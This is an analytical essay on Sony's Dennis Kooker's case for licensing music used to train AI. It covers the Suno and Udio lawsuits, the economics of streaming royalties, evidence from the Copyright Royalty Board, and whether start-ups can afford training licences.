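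The streaming figures may understate the competition. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, but other services may not. The figures also exclude songs played inside Suno's own app and work that composers lose when companies generate background music with AI. Courts consider potential harm as well as present harm. Kooker is right that AI songs compete with human ones, but there is little evidence that they have taken much of the streaming market. Kooker's principle doesn't specify how much competition is enough, which a court weighing market effect will have to decide.

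### Sony's suits against Suno and Udio

The three major labels sued the music generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. Of the three, Sony and Universal are still suing Suno, and only Sony is still suing Udio.

In August 2026 Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused to let the labels add about 61,000 recordings to the first Suno case and suggested a separate suit. The labels filed one on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). They allege that Suno copied the recordings for training and got many of them by ripping audio from YouTube with tools that bypass its "rolling cipher", which the labels say is a technical protection against copying. Bypassing such a measure can break a separate law, so Suno could be liable for that even if its training is fair use.

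The complaint also covers Suno's newer v6 models. The labels argue that Suno found "a roundabout way" to train them on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Suno has a licence from Warner but not from Sony or Universal.

In its answer, Suno admitted taking training audio from YouTube with the downloading tool YT-DLP but denied that this was unlawful, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Besides fair use, it pleaded copyright misuse, alleging that the labels are trying to extend a monopoly over music. Green (2026) reports in *Humans 1, AI 0* that Suno has already lost a case to the music rights society GEMA in Europe, which has no general fair use defence.

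The Udio litigation has followed a similar course. Sony filed a second suit in New York after the court refused to let it expand the first, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. The new suit covers 30,117 recordings. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio continues to argue that its AI training was ‘quintessential fair use’* reports that Udio calls its training "quintessential fair use" and says that, if it did infringe, damages should be "as low as $200 per work". That would come to about $6 million, compared with about $4.5 billion at $150,000 per work, the legal maximum for wilful infringement.

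None of these cases has produced a ruling on fair use. On 30 October 2026, Suno asked Judge Saylor to pause the second suit until he rules on fair use in the first. Suno said that ruling might also settle whether the labels' dilution theory holds. The same day, Saylor set a deadline of 22 June 2027 for the motions on fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Sony and Suno will therefore probably wait until at least the second half of 2027 for an answer, and the losing side could then appeal.

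## Licensing as a market: his case and the doubts about it

Kooker believes paid streaming exists because record labels could refuse to license their music. Spotify could not lawfully offer Sony's recordings without a contract, so it had to negotiate. Without that requirement, he said in March 2025, "there wouldn't be a paid subscription model today", nor its 750 million subscribers, Music Week reported. He expects that AI developers who have to ask permission will also negotiate, and that new products will follow.

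Kooker's evidence that labels are willing to bargain is Sony's own volume of business. He told the Senate in 2023 that Sony made about 600 new agreements a year. The figure shows that Sony has the staff to negotiate agreements and does so routinely, but it isn't evidence that thousands of other rights owners can or do the same.

Kooker's history of streaming also gives copyright too much credit. In his 2014 testimony, he partly blamed "massive online piracy" for the fall in US recorded-music sales from $14.5 billion in 1999 to just under $7 billion in 2013. Copyright was in force throughout. By the time Spotify asked for a licence, Sony's old business was collapsing, which gave Sony a reason to take a risk on a free service. Copyright is probably why Spotify had to pay, but the labels may have agreed to a deal because their sales were falling. AI companies face stronger sellers, whose worldwide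 revenue grew 6.4% in 2025, and a label that is doing well is under less pressure to agree quickly.

### The market-distortion argument

In March 2025 Kooker argued that AI companies want governments to remove a cost that their competitors have to pay. He considers data an ordinary business expense for a generator, as songs are for a streaming service, "unless you're able to convince governments to give it to you for free". A company that gets data for free can undercut those that pay for it.

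Kooker mentioned a subscription price of $11 a month. If a service passes two thirds of that to rights holders, it keeps about $3.70 for everything else. A rival that pays nothing for music could charge $3.70 and have just as much left. Two thirds is realistic, since Spotify took in €15.673 billion in 2024 and paid rights holders just under €11 billion, or about 70%, according to Complete Music Update's *Record industry's modest growth should make other industries jealous says IFPI boss* (2025).

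The example fits best when both companies sell AI music and only one has paid for its training data. It fits less well when the licensed company is Spotify, because a subscriber who wants to hear Adele can't get her recordings from a music generator. Kooker blurred this difference when he said that AI companies were asking, in effect, for streaming services not to have to pay for content. An exception for training would let a developer copy recordings to build a model, but Spotify would still need a licence to play them.

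He also assumes that developers should pay for the music they train on, which courts are deciding under fair use. The low price is unfair only if they should. A developer that trained only on music in the public domain could charge $3.70 too, and nobody would call that a distortion. Kooker's argument about investment is better. He testified in 2014 that most of Sony's releases lose money and that the company eventually writes off most advances to artists. If AI songs took a large share of the income from the hits, Sony would have less to spend on new musicians.

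Kooker estimated that licensed services pay "probably in excess of $50 billion annually" for music. That looks too high. Record companies' worldwide revenue in 2024 was $29.6 billion, including CDs and vinyl, and about $20.4 billion of it came from streaming. Songwriters and publishers get paid separately, but Complete Music Update says most of Spotify's payments go to the owners of recordings. If recordings get more than half of what streaming services pay, the total is below $41 billion. Kooker may have been counting other kinds of licensing. In any case, the figure measures what services pay to play music, and nobody has proposed abolishing those payments. An exception would reduce them only to the extent that listeners switched to AI music.

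### Innovation, national security and the British retreat

Kooker was answering proposals that AI companies had sent the White House the week before, for its planned AI policy. In OpenAI's proposal, its vice president of global affairs, Lehane (2025), argued that China was "unlikely to respect the IP regimes" of democratic countries and probably had the same data already, so restricting American developers would put them at a disadvantage while doing little for creators. Lehane wanted the government to preserve the models' "ability to learn from copyrighted material" and so avoid "forfeiting our AI lead to the PRC". OpenAI also called fair use for AI "a matter of national security" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy warns*, 2025).

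"I don't think a music generation tool is going to make anyone safer," Kooker replied, and if one did, that would be a reason to protect copyright more. The first half is a good answer for song generators, because OpenAI was worried about general models, and the United States could require licences for song generators without weakening general models. But Kooker's broad request to Congress might also cover a general model trained on lyrics. His reply doesn't address that case, or the case of a foreign company that trains a song generator where the law allows it and sells the songs to Americans.

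Google argued that copyright exceptions help AI innovation. It asked the White House for exceptions that "allow for the use of copyrighted, publicly available material for AI training", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In a response to the British government a month earlier, Google (2025) had written that it was "no coincidence" that AI had become established in countries with fair use or a text and data mining exception, such as Japan and Singapore. That is a correlation, and the United States has other advantages, including money and engineers. Kooker's counterexample was Spotify, which became one of Europe's 20 most valuable companies while paying for its music. Spotify shows that a technology company can grow under licences, but it is weaker evidence about AI models that learn from billions of works of every kind.

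In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, Sag (2025) defended current law and also told the White House that the government "must be ready to act" if the courts decide that training on copyrighted works is not fair use. Both sides therefore want a political remedy in case they lose in court.

Kooker's side has done better in Britain. The government had consulted on a text and data mining exception for AI companies, but in March 2026 it was thinking again "rather than steaming ahead", as IFPI's chief executive, Victoria Oakley, put it to Music Week. She took this as a sign that governments want licensing to happen. But dropping a proposed exception leaves the existing law in place, and doesn't create the record-keeping duty Kooker wants or make anyone sign a licence.

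### What he told the royalty judges in 2014

Kooker made much the same argument about internet radio long before generative AI. US law gives some online services a statutory licence, which lets them play any released recording without asking the owner as long as they pay a rate set by three Copyright Royalty Judges. The licence covers services like Pandora, where the listener picks a style or an artist and the service picks the songs. Spotify lets subscribers choose the exact song, so it needs a direct licence from each label.

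The judges set the rates for five years at a time. They must estimate what a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed to without the statutory licence, as the Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Ephemeral Recording and Webcasting Digital* (2016) explains. Kooker testified for SoundExchange, which collects the royalties and wanted higher rates for 2016 to 2020.

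He argued that a low statutory rate also lowers the prices labels negotiate. Pandora and Spotify compete for the same hours of listening. As Pandora got better at tailoring its stations to each user, fewer people had a reason to pay for Spotify, which then had less to pay Sony. Kooker calculated that Pandora's yearly advertising revenue was $6.42 per user, while many directly licensed services earned $119.88 per paying subscriber, nearly 19 times as much.

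The comparison is lopsided because it sets people who listen for free against people who pay. It leaves out Spotify's free listeners, which raises Spotify's average. Kooker also agreed under cross-examination that he had presented "no known empirical evidence" that services like Pandora substitute for services like Spotify, according to the transcript in the Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Ephemeral Recording and Digital Performance* (2015).

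His account of what a statutory licence leaves out is more useful for AI. Sony's direct deals gave it several kinds of control that the statutory licence did not. It demanded security measures, detailed reports, and the right to audit a service's technology and accounts. It usually signed for only one to three years, since "five years is an eternity in the digital marketplace". It could also hold back some recordings, for example to give one service an exclusive.

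A statutory licence for AI training would address the complaint that developers can't find all the owners, because developers would pay one collecting body and leave it to find them. But the owners could not refuse, and Kooker's 2014 testimony suggests that he would also object to the lack of audits and security terms. Short-term contracts are a harder problem, even in a direct deal. A streaming service takes songs down when its licence ends, but a trained model keeps what it learned from them, so the contract has to say whether the developer may go on using the model.

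### How free the free market was

SoundExchange based its proposal on the contracts that labels had negotiated with on-demand ("interactive") services like Spotify. Its economist, Daniel Rubinfeld, argued that these deals showed what music was worth because they were voluntary. The Copyright Royalty Board disagreed in part, finding "substantial, unrebutted evidence that the interactive services market is not effectively competitive."

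The judges reasoned that an on-demand service needs all three major labels. A subscriber who can't find a favourite singer will leave, so Spotify can't drop Sony and make do with Universal. Sellers normally cut prices to win business from rivals, but no label can take another's place, so none has a reason to cut its price. The judges called this "complementary oligopoly" power.

Economists for the streaming services argued that the result can be worse than a monopoly, an idea that goes back to Antoine Cournot in 1838. Suppose, for example, that a service needs licences for three catalogues and passes their cost on to its subscribers. It would have 12 million subscribers if the licences were free, and it loses a million for each dollar the licences add to the monthly price.

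- If one company owns all three catalogues, it earns most by charging $6. The service has 6 million subscribers, and the owner makes $36 million a month.
- If three labels own one catalogue each, each ends up charging $3, because none can earn more by changing its price while the others stay put. The licences now cost $9, the service has 3 million subscribers, and the labels make $27 million between them.

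Subscribers pay more and the labels earn less. Each label ignores the harm that its own price does to the other two.

Kooker's testimony helped the other side here. He said Sony had "never cut [its] price responding to a competitor's proposal or for more plays". Executives from Universal and Warner gave similar answers. SoundExchange pointed to the hard bargaining behind the contracts, but Rubinfeld conceded that monopolists bargain with their customers too.

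The judges still used the contracts as a starting point. They had evidence from Pandora and iHeart that labels accept lower rates when a service can steer listeners towards cheaper music, and they adjusted the negotiated prices accordingly. For 2016 they set rates of $2.20 per thousand plays for subscription services and $1.70 for free ones. SoundExchange had asked for at least $2.50 for both. The judges did not find that the majors had broken competition law, and said nobody had proved that the majors' dominance came from anticompetitive acts.

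Kooker says that "free market deals" built streaming. Both sides signed those deals voluntarily, but competition between the major labels did little to hold down prices. That weakens his case for treating whatever price a label negotiates for training data as fair.

Training licences would not necessarily have the same problem. A user who asks a generator for a sad country song doesn't know or care whose recordings it learned from. If Sony asks too much, the developer can train on Warner's catalogue and independent music, much as Pandora can play more music from a cheaper label. Competition could therefore work better here than in streaming. But a product built around famous songs or singers would need particular catalogues, as Spotify does.

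Past copying also changes the bargaining. A developer that has already trained on all three majors' recordings needs each of them to drop its claims, since a deal with Warner would not end Sony's lawsuit. Each label is then as hard for the developer to replace as it is for Spotify.

Darius Van Arman, a co-owner of the independent label group Secretly, told the royalty judges that some digital services wouldn't really negotiate with his company and sent it "take-it-or-leave-it" offers, often at the last minute. Secretly got better terms through Merlin, an agency that bargains for many independent labels and lets each one accept or decline the deal. An AI company could treat small labels the same way, and a legal right to refuse would help them less if they couldn't afford to turn down the money.

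### Whether developers can get the licences

Andreessen Horowitz had argued that licensing is unworkable at the scale AI needs, and that only the largest technology companies could pay for it. Kooker told the Senate that setting clear rules early would create "an even playing field for all participants". In his view, delay hurts honest start-ups because they have to compete with "rogue players" that take the music without paying.

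Kooker is right that a start-up with licences suffers if its rivals need none. But a rule that applies equally to everyone can still cost a small company more, depending largely on how the label charges. A start-up with few customers pays little if the label takes a share of revenue, but only a rich company can enter if the label wants a large sum in advance. Many of the streaming contracts that Rubinfeld studied included a minimum payment per play, which a service owes even if it earns almost nothing.

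Vermillio, the start-up behind the David Gilmour remix, shows that a small company can work with Sony, though the remix needed only one album. Sony later invested in Vermillio. Such investment is one way for a start-up to afford a licence, but it also gives the label a financial reason to favour some start-ups over others.

Klay is better evidence for Kooker. It has licences from all three major labels, which disproves the claim that only a technology giant can get them. But it may not be a typical start-up, since one of its founders used to have Kooker's job.

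Collective agreements partly address the problem of scale. In June 2026 the National Music Publishers' Association announced agreements with Udio and Klay, which it called the first industry-wide AI licences for publishers, according to The Next Web's *From AI deals to streaming fraud, the music industry is wrestling with*. An agreement like these, or one with Merlin, can replace many separate negotiations and still let owners decide whether to join, but it can't secure consent from owners nobody can find.

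Suno, which settled with Warner in November 2025, may be testing how much a developer can do with a licence from only one major label. If it built its v6 models without using Sony's or Universal's recordings, even indirectly, it has shown that a leading generator doesn't need Sony's catalogue, which would limit what Sony can charge. But Sony and Universal say Suno did use their music indirectly, and if they are right, v6 doesn't show that one major's catalogue is enough.

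Oakley counted a dozen AI licensing deals in the year to March 2026, plus more than 20 other partnerships between music companies and AI firms. That is growth from almost nothing, but it is small next to the 600 agreements a year that Sony alone was making in 2023. The count also doesn't separate licences to train a general-purpose generator from narrower projects.

The companies have not published the terms, so outsiders can't tell what a developer pays per recording, whether it pays once or every time someone generates a song, or whether it must retire a model when the licence ends. Without those facts, they can't judge whether an ordinary start-up could afford the same deal. The Trichordist's *The AI "License" That Isn't*, a post on a musicians' advocacy blog, warns artists that AI companies may offer a "license" that is really a promise not to sue, but it doesn't show how common such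 contracts are.

Lawsuits make the prices even harder to interpret. Suno's payment to Warner settled a lawsuit as well as licensing future use, and the total doesn't show how much was for each. The Klay and Vermillio deals are easier to interpret because the majors had not sued either company. But Klay signed while the labels were suing its competitors, which made a licence worth more to it. Kooker could fairly reply that copyright is supposed to make companies negotiate by letting owners sue them. But deals made under that threat can't show what developers would pay if courts ruled that training is fair use.
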